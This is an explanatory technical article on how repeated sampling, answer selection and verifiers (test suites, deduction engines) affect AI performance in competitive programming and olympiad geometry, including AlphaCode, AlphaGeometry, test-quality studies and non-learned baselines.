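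Larger models gain more from extra samples. The two models tie at 1,000 samples, but the larger one is 1.7 points ahead at a million. Interpolating between the measured points suggests that the larger model would need about 340,000 samples to match the smaller one's score at a million. Each of its samples takes more computation, but Li and colleagues found that larger models eventually do better even when total computation is equal.

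In Brown and colleagues' data, by contrast, the curves of models from the same family have about the same shape, and a better model's curve lies further to the left on the logarithmic scale. The two findings may be compatible. The curve for a whole test is a stretched S, flat at first and steepest in the middle. AlphaCode's models solved only about a third of the problems, so they were probably still on the lower part of the S, where a better model's curve is also steeper at the same number of candidates.

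AlphaCode 2 brought a much larger improvement. About 100 of its samples match a million from the original, so Google DeepMind puts its efficiency per sample at over 10,000 times the original's. On the twelve contests in that test, AlphaCode 2 therefore solved about 25% of problems with 100 samples, matching the original's result, and 43% with a million. That is a gain of 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in samples, close to the average of 4.4 points that the original gained on its own validation problems. The efficiency figure counts samples, not computation, and some of the improvement comes from the scoring model that picks a program from each cluster.

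### Choosing ten programs

Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which programs to submit:

- **Ten random samples.** The solve rate stays flat however many samples the model draws, because ten random programs out of a million are no better than ten out of a thousand.
- **Ten random samples that pass the example tests.** The solve rate now rises with the number of samples.
- **Example tests, then clustering.** The solve rate rises further.
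- **Perfect selection.** The result is pass@k.

The team reports a "large gap" between perfect selection and the best of the other methods, but gives its size only in a graph. The benefit of clustering itself depends on the number of samples, as the results for the one-billion-parameter model show:

| Selection method | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests only | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
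| Example tests and clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

On average, 0.59% of this model's samples pass the example tests. Out of 1,000 samples, about six programs pass, and the system can often submit all of them, so there is little to select. Out of a million, about 5,900 pass, which is far more than it can submit. The 41-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this pattern, because clustering helped it most at 1,000 samples, by 4.1 points.

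Submitting more programs improves AlphaCode's ranking only modestly, and it is inefficient. In the second and third Codeforces runs, the team also let AlphaCode make more than ten submissions per problem. On average, 48.8% of participants then ranked above it, compared with 54.3% over all three runs under the limit. It made an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the limit.

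Selection is harder still when there are no tests to run. On MATH, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of a Llama 3 model from 82.9% to 98.44% by going from 100 samples to 10,000. When they picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), the best accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Bay and Yearick explain why a vote stops improving. More samples give a more accurate picture of which answer the model produces most often. If that answer is wrong, the vote becomes more and more certain to return it. They conclude that a few dozen samples are enough for a vote.

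AlphaCode's clustering has a similar limit, although it is allowed to submit ten answers instead of one. As the number of samples grows, each cluster's share of the programs stabilizes. If the correct cluster then ranks eleventh or lower, drawing more samples won't move it into the top ten. This may partly explain why AlphaCode's curve bends at the end.

### Wider searches in geometry

AlphaGeometry has no such selection problem, since it can stop at the first proof, but enlarging its search still brings diminishing returns. The full search, which may test about 230,000 diagrams per problem, solved 25 of the 30 olympiad problems. With a beam of 8 instead of 512, the search tested at most about 3,900 diagrams per problem and still solved 21. Trinh and colleagues also solved 21 with the full beam but only two steps instead of 16, which allows at most 1,056 diagrams.

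The engine alone solves 14 problems. About a thousand diagrams therefore brought seven more, and the remaining 229,000 brought only four.

Chervonyi and colleagues found that a still larger search did not help AlphaGeometry2, although Trinh and colleagues had thought it might. With a single search tree, a beam of 128, four steps and 32 suggestions per diagram worked best, and increasing the beam or the number of suggestions did not solve more problems.

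The variety of the suggestions mattered a great deal. The team tested the model without a search tree on 26 problems that need auxiliary constructions. It solved two with greedy decoding and nine with 32 samples at temperature 1. At lower temperatures the model repeated itself too often, and at higher ones it wrote more constructions that broke the rules of the engine's language.

A wider search stops helping when *p* is close to zero for all the remaining problems. The model may almost never suggest the right point, or the engine may lack the rules to finish the proof once it has the point, in which case *p* is exactly zero.

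### A better model or more samples?

For a hard problem, multiplying *p* by ten has the same effect as drawing ten times as many samples, so the choice depends on which takes fewer resources. Under log-linear scaling, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many samples as the last. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase, the original AlphaCode would have needed about ten billion samples per problem to go from 25% to AlphaCode 2's 43%. This estimate assumes that the curve stays straight, but it was already bending at a million samples.

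Improvements in training were often worth more than a tenfold increase in samples. The one-billion-parameter model solved 10.4% of the validation problems with 10,000 samples before the AlphaCode team changed its fine-tuning, and 12.4% with only 1,000 samples afterward. Pre-training on GitHub code mattered even more. Without it, the model needed 100,000 samples to solve 10.5%. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies how training affects the gains from sampling in a simplified linear model, where training reduces the share of very hard cases that limit the success rate when many samples are drawn.

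A model with a higher *p* also makes selection easier, because the cluster of correct programs makes up a larger share of its samples and is more likely to be among the ten that the system submits. Drawing more samples from the same model barely changes that share, because it adds correct and incorrect programs in the same proportions.

A third option is to generate each sample faster. AlphaCode's faster network design can write about 128,000 samples in the time the standard design takes to write 10,000. Both designs solve about 17% of the problems with 10,000 samples, but the faster one solves 21.5% with 100,000.

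A smaller model can do better than a larger one given the same amount of computation. Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters this way. The larger one needs about nine times as much computation per token, so on hard problems it does better only if its *p* is more than about nine times as high. The smaller model always had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics problems and on the Lean theorems, but the larger one almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

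Brown and colleagues also compared costs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, at 2024 prices. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, cost $10.80 for the whole set and solved 29.6% of the issues. One attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. With 250 attempts per issue, which would cost about $540 at the same rate, the DeepSeek model solved 56%. The results for repeated attempts apply only if the user can recognise a correct one. The researchers used the projects' own tests for this, which a programmer fixing a new bug may not have.

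Training takes the same amount of computing however many problems the model later attempts, but sampling takes more with each problem. For AlphaCode, training and sampling both took hundreds of petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Extra samples are therefore most worthwhile for a small number of hard problems with a reliable checker.

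## What happens when the checker is wrong?

Suppose that one in 100,000 of a model's programs is correct, and that every correct program passes the tests, but so does one in 1,000 of the wrong ones. Out of a million samples, ten correct programs and about 1,000 wrong ones would pass, so only about 1% of the programs that pass would be correct.

In general, let *p* be the share of candidates that are right, *r* the share of right candidates that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The share of accepted candidates that are right is

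$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Drawing more samples doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are right. Ten million samples produce 100 right programs and about 10,000 wrong ones that pass the tests, so the share is still about 1%. A stricter checker raises it. If the tests accept only one wrong program in 100,000, half of the accepted programs are right, and at one in a million about 91% are. With the original tests, the share would also reach 50% if the model wrote right programs 100 times as often.

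Rejecting correct candidates usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a checker rejects half of the correct candidates at random, drawing twice as many samples makes up for the loss. Drawing more samples fails to help only if the checker rejects every correct candidate for a problem.

Extra samples can also inflate pass@k, because one false positive is enough to count a problem as solved. If a model can never solve a problem, but the tests accept one in 1,000 of its wrong programs, the benchmark records a false success 0.1% of the time with one sample, 63% with 1,000 samples, and almost always with 10,000.

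AlphaCode relies on tests both to choose which programs to submit and to score them. A wrong program that passes the example tests can waste one of the ten submissions, although clustering limits how many are wasted this way. If it also passes the hidden tests, it counts as correct and raises the system's score.

### AlphaCode's hand check

To find out how often the second mistake happens, Li and colleagues took 50 problems from each dataset for which their one-billion-parameter model had written a program that passed the tests, and checked one such program per problem by hand. APPS is an older collection of programming problems, and the "raw" version of CodeContests has only the tests the team could collect from the web.

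| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

HumanEval has no figure for slow programs because most of its problems set no time limit. The model drew a million samples per problem on CodeContests, 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. Li and colleagues note that drawing fewer samples tends to produce fewer false positives, so the comparison favors the two older datasets, APPS and HumanEval.

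The raw tests were weak partly because Codeforces cuts off the display of tests longer than about 400 characters. The team therefore made new tests by mutation, randomly changing existing inputs. They flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered whole numbers, and swapped or replaced characters in strings. To find the correct output, they ran 30 correct human programs on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. For 6.3% of the problems, they couldn't reach 200 because the input format was too complicated.

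A single mutation can expose a wrong program. In the Backspace problem, the program that prints YES only when *s* ends with *t* is right when *s* is "ababa" and *t* is "ba". Changing the fourth letter of *s* gives "abaca". The program now prints NO, but the correct answer is still YES, because pressing Backspace instead of typing *c* deletes the *a* before it, and typing the last *a* restores it.

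The team also dropped validation and test problems with too few tests. Each remaining problem has at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs, so a program that always prints YES can't pass.

Together, these steps cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%, or two of the 50 in the final check. Another 21 were correct but too slow. Mutation mostly changes an input's contents rather than its length, so it rarely produces the huge inputs that make a slow program run out of time.

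Two wrong programs out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The 46% also doesn't apply directly to AlphaCode's published solve rates. With ten submissions per problem, the one-billion-parameter model solved at most 28.4% of the 117 validation problems, or about 33, so the 50 problems in the check must include some that it solved only because any of a million samples could count. False positives are more common on such problems. The Codeforces results don't have this weakness, because the contest's own tests judged those programs.

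### Tests that break the rules

An input can be illegal even when 30 correct programs agree on the output. For example, a problem statement may specify that a network contains no loops, and a mutation may add one. If the 30 programs still print the same thing, the test stays in the dataset. Another correct program that relies on there being no loops may then crash and be marked wrong.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the generated tests in CodeContests have invalid inputs. For each problem, a language model wrote a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys every rule in the problem statement. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests passed.

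They then ran the tests on 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, treating the verdict recorded with each submission as correct. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, partly because some test inputs were illegal and partly because CodeContests compares each output with a single stored answer, even when a problem allows many. In one such problem, the program must order *n* tasks when some must come before others, and there can be up to *n*! valid orders.

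Wang and colleagues replaced the mutated tests. A language model writes a program that generates inputs, including awkward cases, and a validator returns illegal inputs to the model with an explanation. A separate program for each problem decides whether an output is acceptable. Even with a quarter as many tests per problem as the original dataset, the new one had over 80% more problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones.

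### Harder tests

Random inputs miss some mistakes, however many inputs are tried. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from all the nodes in a tree to its root, where every node except the root hangs from another node. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. If a tree of 100,000 nodes grows by attaching each new node to a random earlier one, the walks take around a million steps in total, and the program passes. If the nodes form one long chain, the walks take about five billion steps, and the program is too slow.

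The team's method is to have a language model describe several flawed programs for a problem and then write generators for inputs that would break them. It tested the results on programs by three language models for 1,253 problems, and took the true verdicts from Codeforces or from official contest tests. This table gives the share of accepted programs that were actually right, for the weakest and strongest of the three models:

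| Tests | Programs written by | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% |
| CodeContests method | GPT-4o | 99.5% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 57.7% |
| HardTests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| HardTests | GPT-4o | 99.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 82.4% |

The formula predicts this pattern. With the same tests, a lower *p*, from a weaker model or a harder problem, leaves a smaller share of right programs among those accepted. On the hardest problems, stricter tests raised that share about fivefold for the weaker model. The kind of mistake matters too: 30% of the models' wrong programs failed for being too slow, compared with 14.9% of wrong human submissions. (He and colleagues quote AlphaCode's 46% as the share of slow programs alone, but it includes the wrong ones.)

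Even official contest tests let some wrong programs through, as *Codehacks* (2025) notes. That paper collects inputs that Codeforces contestants have used to break each other's accepted solutions. In *CodeHacker* (2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues automated this with an agent that reads a wrong program, runs small experiments on it and writes an input meant to break it. The attempt counts only if the input is legal, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the wrong program fails.

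The agent worked on programs that a dataset's tests had accepted but the official tests had rejected. With the best language model, DeepSeek V3.2, it broke 64.8% of them, compared with 23.8% when that model's reasoning mode was off. So finding a test that breaks a plausible program is itself a hard search problem, which the agent approaches by generating candidate tests and verifying them.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, improve tests by feedback instead. A language model writes a test generator, the system runs the tests on known right and wrong programs, and the model revises the generator after reading about the mistakes, up to three times. Both papers compared their tests with earlier sets, but they got quite different figures:

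| Test set | Right accepted, Cai and colleagues | Wrong rejected, Cai and colleagues | Right accepted, Shi and colleagues | Wrong rejected, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 83.8% | 89.4% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 90.9% | – | – |
| CodeHacker's tests | – | – | 95.9% | 96.3% |

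Cai and colleagues used about 11 million submissions. Shi and colleagues' figures cover 1,000 problems with a single correct output and exclude illegal tests, which removes the two main reasons correct programs fail. This probably explains much of the gap on HardTests. Cai and colleagues attribute its 68% to too much attention to edge cases, but the 98% in the other column suggests that the edge cases are mostly fair.

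The two rebuilt sets also had an advantage in these comparisons. Cai and colleagues revised their tests using programs from the same pool they later used to score them, and CodeHacker's inputs came from attacks on submissions known to be wrong. *AetherCode* (2025) reports tests, partly written by experts, that classify every program in its collection correctly, but they could still miss a new model's mistake if no program in the collection made it.

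The 76.3% for CodeContests is consistent with AlphaCode's 4%. The tests reject 76.3% of wrong programs and accept about 24%, while the 4% is the share of wrong programs among those accepted. Wrong human submissions are also often near misses, which makes them harder to catch than a typical bad sample.

Checker errors have a modest effect on the benchmark scores of today's strong models. Shi and colleagues rescored several models with one attempt per problem. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, which means about 2% of its accepted programs were wrong. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so nearly 7% of its accepted programs were wrong. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had been 0.2 points apart, swapped ranks.

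Bad tests do more damage when a model learns from them. In reinforcement learning on code, a program typically earns a reward if it passes all the tests, so a false positive rewards an incorrect program. He et al. trained the same small model twice on about 5,000 problems, once with tests from an older dataset, TACO, and once with their own harder tests. On 105 new problems with ten attempts each, the original model solved 56.2%, the model trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1%, and the model trained with the harder tests solved 64.8%. Cai et al. found a similar gap in a different model, which solved 34.6% of problems after training with their tests and 27.1% after training with those of CodeContests, at one attempt per problem.

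### A gap in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs

AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, DDAR, should never accept a wrong proof if its rules, the drawing it consults and the translation of the problem are all correct. Trinh and colleagues write that the system verifies each proof step both logically and numerically. But *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 olympiad proofs is invalid.

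The proof is for the first problem of the 2020 IMO, and the fault is in step 9. The step starts from two equal pairs of angles:

$$\angle OPM = \angle ONM, \qquad \angle ODE = \angle ONE.$$

The proof concludes that the angle between *PO* and *AM* equals the angle between *DO* and *AZ*. The first is the angle *OPM*, because *P*, *A* and *M* lie on one line, and the second is the angle *ODE*, because *A*, *Z*, *D* and *E* lie on one line. The conclusion therefore needs *ONM* and *ONE* to be equal. They are equal if *M*, *N* and *E* lie on one line, but the proof never shows this.

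A numerical check can't reveal such a gap if the missing fact is true in the drawing, because all the measurements then agree. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake. It may be in the step that writes out the proof rather than in the search. DDAR stores facts about points on a line in a graph and applies some rules implicitly, spelling them out only when it writes the finished proof as text, so it could have derived the missing fact and then lost it. In either case the printed proof is invalid, and Duan and colleagues count 24 solved problems instead of 25. For their own prover, they had an IMO gold medallist read the proofs.

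Sicca and colleagues found a different kind of flaw in the 2009 proof, which holds for only one of two positions of an added point. DDAR reads details such as the orientation of triangles from a single drawing, which may show only one of the possible cases.

AlphaGeometry2 includes these readings in its proofs. Chervonyi and colleagues added three kinds of statement:

- "sameclock" says that two triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise;
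- "noverlap" says that two points are distinct;
- "lessthan" says that one segment is shorter than another.

AlphaGeometry2's engine needs to compare lengths when it uses a theorem about triangles that share two side lengths and an angle not between those sides. Suppose *AB* is 10, *BC* is 6 and the angle at *A* is 30 degrees. Then *AC* can be about 5.3 or about 12.0, so two such triangles need not be congruent. If *BC* is 12, only one triangle is possible. The theorem therefore applies when *AB* is less than *BC*, and a proof that uses it must state that inequality on a separate line. The engine still takes the inequality from a drawing, but a reader can see where the proof relies on it and ask whether it holds in every diagram.

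### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A deduction engine cannot tell whether a problem's translation means the same as the original. In AlphaGeometry's language, the theorem that a triangle with equal sides *AB* and *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C* ends with the goal "eqangle b a b c c b c a". This says that the turn from *BA* to *BC* equals the turn from *CB* to *CA*. If a translator swaps the last two lines, *CB* and *CA*, the goal becomes false for almost every such triangle. With angles of 70 degrees at *B* and *C*, one turn is 70 degrees and the other is 110, because the engine counts turns modulo 180 degrees. This mistake is immediately visible in the drawing.

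A drawing doesn't help if the translation is true but weaker than the original problem. For example, the translation of the first problem of the 2004 IMO doesn't require *P* to lie between *B* and *C*, so AlphaGeometry's proof doesn't establish that it does. A human grader could fairly ask for that step.

Automatic translation also produces many errors that a drawing can catch. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate olympiad problems for a new benchmark. It could express only about half of the problems as a series of constructions, and fewer than 20% of them had a translation that also passed a numerical check. People then corrected the rest where the language could express them.

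For the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind had experts translate the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the contest released them, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof. It chose this approach after consulting the judges. The geometry problem went to AlphaGeometry2 because Lean's mathematical library lacked much of the necessary geometry, such as facts about inscribed circles, and many such problems were impractical even to state.

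### Missing proofs and false ones

A weak test suite usually errs by accepting wrong programs, while a deduction engine usually errs by failing to prove true statements. DDAR's *f* in the formula is close to zero, so almost everything it accepts is right, however rarely the model suggests a useful point. This is why AlphaGeometry can search about 230,000 diagrams and stop at the first proof. With tests that accepted one wrong candidate in 1,000, the same search would produce about 230 false successes per problem.

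DDAR's weakness is that *r* can be exactly zero, as it is for the third problem of the 2021 IMO, which its language can't fully express. Extending the language or adding rules can fix this, but each new rule must be valid in every diagram where the engine applies it. If a faulty rule led to a false proof in one diagram in 100,000, a full search would produce at least one false proof about 90% of the time.

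## Was it the language model or the deduction engine that solved the geometry?

Trinh and colleagues' results favour the language model. Its constructions raised DDAR's score from 14 of the 30 olympiad problems to 25, far more than GPT-4's suggestions or hand-written recipes did. *Euclid-Omni* reports a similar pattern with another engine, Euclidea, which takes its axioms from Euclid's *Elements*. Euclidea solves 16 of the 30 problems alone, 17 with points from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 with points from a model trained on geometry.

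These comparisons show that well-chosen points help. Whether a trained model is needed to choose them depends on how well other methods do, and later researchers found much better alternatives than those in the original test.

### Wu's method, tested again

The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published his algebraic method in 1978. It can prove, for example, that if *AB* is perpendicular to *BC* and *M* is the midpoint of *AC*, then *M* is as far from *A* as from *B*. With *B* at (0, 0), *A* at (*a*, 0), *C* at (0, *b*) and *M* at (*x*, *y*), the midpoint premise becomes 2*x* − *a* = 0 and 2*y* − *b* = 0. The goal is (*x* − *a*)² + *y*² = *x*² + *y*², which simplifies to *a*² − 2*ax* = 0. The left side is −*a*(2*x* − *a*), a multiple of 2*x* − *a*, so it is zero whenever the premises hold.

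Harder theorems need a systematic way to find such multiples. The method first rearranges the premises *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>*k*</sub> so that each equation introduces only one new unknown. It then divides the goal *g* by them one at a time, multiplying through where necessary to avoid fractions, and arrives at

$$c\,g = h_1 f_1 + \dots + h_k f_k + r.$$

If the remainder *r* is zero, the goal holds wherever the premises hold and *c* isn't zero. The condition on *c* usually excludes degenerate diagrams, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

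*Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (2012) traces the method's success to Wu's observation that remarkably many geometry theorems stay true when the coordinates are complex numbers. The method can therefore rely on polynomial arithmetic alone. But its simplest version fails to prove some true theorems.

Trinh and colleagues gave Wu's method 48 hours per problem and reported that it solved ten of the 30. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems by hand into the format of JGEX, a geometry program that includes the method. JGEX lacked the constructions to state four of them. Wu's method solved 15 of the other 26 on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Fourteen took less than five seconds each and the fifteenth took three minutes. On the 11 it couldn't solve, the laptop ran out of memory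 within five minutes.

The rise from 10 to 15 most likely came from how the problems were translated. Trinh and colleagues had also used JGEX, and more computing can't explain the rise because the laptop had far less time. Shen and colleagues point out that algebraic methods are sensitive to the choice of coordinates and to how a problem is formulated.

Sinha and colleagues also ran Wu's method and DDAR side by side, stopping when either succeeded. Together they solved 21 problems on the laptop, with a limit of five minutes each. Wu's method thus adds seven problems to the 14 that DDAR solves alone, while AlphaGeometry's language model adds 11. On the same partial-credit measure, gold medallists average 25.9, silver medallists 22.9 and bronze medallists 19.3, so this pair, which has no learned component, falls between bronze and silver.

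Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27 problems. Wu's method added the third problem of 2021 and the half of the first problem of 2008 that AlphaGeometry had missed. The 2021 result is odd, because Sicca and colleagues had found that AlphaGeometry's version of that theorem is false if *D* lies outside the triangle. Polynomial equations can't express that *D* lies inside it either, so the two programs probably worked on slightly different statements.

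In Shen and colleagues' prover, a language model and computer algebra work on the same proof. The model breaks the proof into smaller claims, computer algebra handles those that suit calculation, and Lean checks the result. On the first problem of 2008, translating everything at once gives 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables. The model's plan replaces them with six systems, each with three quadratic equations in ten variables, plus two small systems at the end. These smaller systems are much less likely to exhaust a computer's memory.

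The team tested the prover on 231 formal statements to measure what each part contributes. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, it proved 73. It proved 29 without the external algebra programs, and 19 when the team also removed the tools that turn geometry into polynomials. With all the tools restored and GPT-5.6-Sol as the model, it proved 175 and showed that 45 others were false. The model and the algebra each made a large difference, so we can't divide the credit between them with a single number.

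### Points chosen at random

Duan and colleagues tested a baseline that chooses the extra points without any learning or neural network. It picks a random construction, such as a midpoint or an intersection, and applies it to random objects in the diagram. After adding several points, it reruns the deduction engine. This baseline runs on ordinary processors and solved 25 of the 30 problems. AlphaGeometry's published score is also 25, but Duan and colleagues discard one of its proofs as faulty, which leaves 24.

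The points are chosen at random, but only from a list of permitted constructions, such as midpoints, reflections and intersections, that people use in proofs. A program that chose arbitrary positions in the plane would almost never find a useful point. The list already contains much of what a beginner learns about adding points. AlphaGeometry's training diagrams also come from a fixed list of constructions, so its model had a similar starting point.

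Duan and colleagues allowed 4,096 attempts per problem, far fewer than AlphaGeometry's full search. If one random attempt in 5,900 succeeds, 4,096 attempts have an even chance of including a success. Their engine solves 15 problems without added points, and the baseline solved ten more. For those ten, useful combinations of points were probably not much rarer than one in 5,900.

A faster engine made so many attempts practical. On the 30 problems, AlphaGeometry's engine takes 42.77 seconds on average and the new one takes 1.75. At those speeds, 4,096 runs would occupy a 64-core computer for about 46 minutes with the old engine and two minutes with the new one, although added points slow both down. Part of the gain comes from rewriting the algebra. To find equalities of the form *a* − *b* = *c* − *d*, the old engine compares differences between pairs of quantities, while the new one compares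 sums, using the equivalent form *a* + *d* = *b* + *c*. This halves the number of values to compare, because reversing the order of a pair changes its difference but not its sum. The new engine can also reason about two names for the same point, which the old one can't do.

### Rules that look for coincidences

Duan and colleagues built a prover called HAGeo on this engine. It gives priority to points that lie on a line or circle not used to construct them. Suppose a triangle has corners *A* = (1, 3), *B* = (0, 0) and *C* = (4, 0). Its three altitudes meet at *H* = (1, 1), and the midpoint of *BC* is *L* = (2, 0). Reflecting *H* in *L* gives the point (3, −1). This point lies on the circle through *A*, *B* and *C*, which has centre (2, 1) and radius √5. The circle was not used to construct the point, so HAGeo treats the point as potentially useful.

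The program finds such coincidences by measuring the drawing, but the engine still has to derive every fact it uses in the proof. Other rules pick out points where three or more lines meet, midpoints that fall on another line or circle, and feet of perpendiculars that lie on a second line. HAGeo lists all the points its rules suggest, picks one at random and adds it. It does this for six rounds, then runs the engine on the enlarged diagram. It also uses some random constructions, to cover problems that the rules don't fit.

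HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. The hand-written recipes in Trinh and colleagues' test solved only 18, but they worked differently from HAGeo. One of them adds the midpoint of *AD* whenever the diagram contains the midpoints of *AB* and *CD*, regardless of its effect in that diagram. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems of the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds each, about as fast as AlphaGeometry2 did.

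### A harder test

Thirty problems are too few to separate scores of 25 and 28. If a solver can handle 83% of such problems in general, its score on a random set of 30 will typically vary by about two, so the gap could be luck. The problems are also fairly easy. Users of ShuZhiMi, a Chinese app for olympiad mathematics, give them an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Duan and colleagues therefore assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 rated problems with an average difficulty of 3.47. Most come from a contest archive on the website Art of Problem Solving. The table shows how many problems each method solved, with the number of attempts in brackets:

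| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points (2,048) | HAGeo (2,048) | Random points (8,192) | HAGeo (8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

AlphaGeometry does worse than random points overall, but its search here is much smaller than the one that solved 25 olympiad problems. To fit the search onto a 64-core computer with one graphics processor, Duan and colleagues used a beam of 16, 64 suggestions per diagram and eight steps. That allows at most 7,232 diagrams, about 3% of the original maximum. At 43 seconds per engine run, checking them all would take 64 cores about 80 minutes, close to the 90-minute limit. The results in the AlphaGeometry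 column therefore depend on its slow engine as well as its model's suggestions.

The other columns all use the same engine, so they show the effect of how points are chosen. With 2,048 attempts, replacing random points with HAGeo's rules raises the number of problems solved from 204 to 263. Quadrupling the number of random attempts adds only 14. With 8,192 attempts, the rules solve 16% more problems than random points in the easiest group and twice as many at difficulty 4 to 5. Choosing points well therefore matters more on harder problems, which are rare among the 30 olympiad problems.

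AlphaGeometry2's 42 of 50 is hard to place on this scale, because it has no published result on HAGeo-409 and Duan and colleagues didn't run HAGeo on the 50. On the original 30 problems, AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 and HAGeo solved 28. AlphaGeometry2 also solved 12 of the other 20. It solved 20 of the 30 hard shortlist problems that Chervonyi and colleagues collected, whereas HAGeo solved nine of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher. The two groups may not be equally hard, and AlphaGeometry2 ran on far more hardware. Still, the difference suggests that a trained system can solve more hard problems than HAGeo's rules can.

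### The model without the engine

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested how well AlphaGeometry2's language model does without the deduction engine. The model was trained on whole proofs, so it can write deductions as well as constructions. The team gave it the olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, drew 32 samples at temperature 1, and let it write each proof to the end instead of stopping after the added points.

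A program then checked each step separately. It put only the facts the step cites into a fresh copy of the engine and allowed only the rule the step names. If the engine derived the step's conclusion and that conclusion matched the drawing, the step counted as verified.

Without further tuning, the language model couldn't write a complete proof, though it made few grammatical mistakes and most of its steps were correct. Some of the steps counted as correct couldn't be verified by the program, and a true statement that doesn't follow from the facts cited still leaves a gap in a proof. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

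A single wrong step can invalidate a long proof. Olympiad theorems take about 50 steps on average in AlphaGeometry's system, judging by Trinh and colleagues' remark that proofs of more than 200 steps are four times as long as the average olympiad proof. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 50-step proof is correct about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 61%. Because the deduction engine writes the deductions, the language model needs to get only a few constructions right.

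Chervonyi and colleagues thought the result supported the idea that language models could work without external tools, but they expected the tools to remain essential until models are faster and stop inventing steps. In their comparison, the general models OpenAI o1 and Gemini thinking solved none of the 50 problems.

General models improved quickly after that. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that at the 2025 olympiad, the Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems that worked in ordinary language each earned full credit on the first five of the six problems, including the geometry problem. A strong enough model can therefore prove an olympiad geometry theorem without a deduction engine.

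### One engine, several sources of points

The scores on the original 30 problems are easier to interpret when grouped by engine:

| Engine | No added points | Random points | Hand-written rules | General language model | Model trained on geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's DDAR | 14 | – | 18 | 15 to 17 | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine | 15 | 25 | 28 | – | – |
| Euclidea | 16 | – | – | 17 | 22 |

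No row has both random points and a trained model, so the table doesn't directly show which is better. The nearest comparison is between searches of similar size. With a beam of 8, which allows about as many tries as Duan and colleagues' 4,096, AlphaGeometry's model adds seven problems to its engine's score, while random points add ten to the other engine's. AlphaGeometry's score of 25 is weak evidence that its model learned to choose points well, because random choices from a sensible list can reach the same score on these problems.

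AlphaGeometry2 offers better evidence for learning. Chervonyi and colleagues tracked how many of the 50 problems one of its models solved during training, using the ordinary beam search. After only 250 training steps, the model solved 27, compared with 16 for the engine alone. It had trained on about 200 million tokens by then, and some of their models trained on a thousand times as many. With so little training, the model may have learned mainly to write valid constructions, which would make it similar to Duan and colleagues' random baseline.

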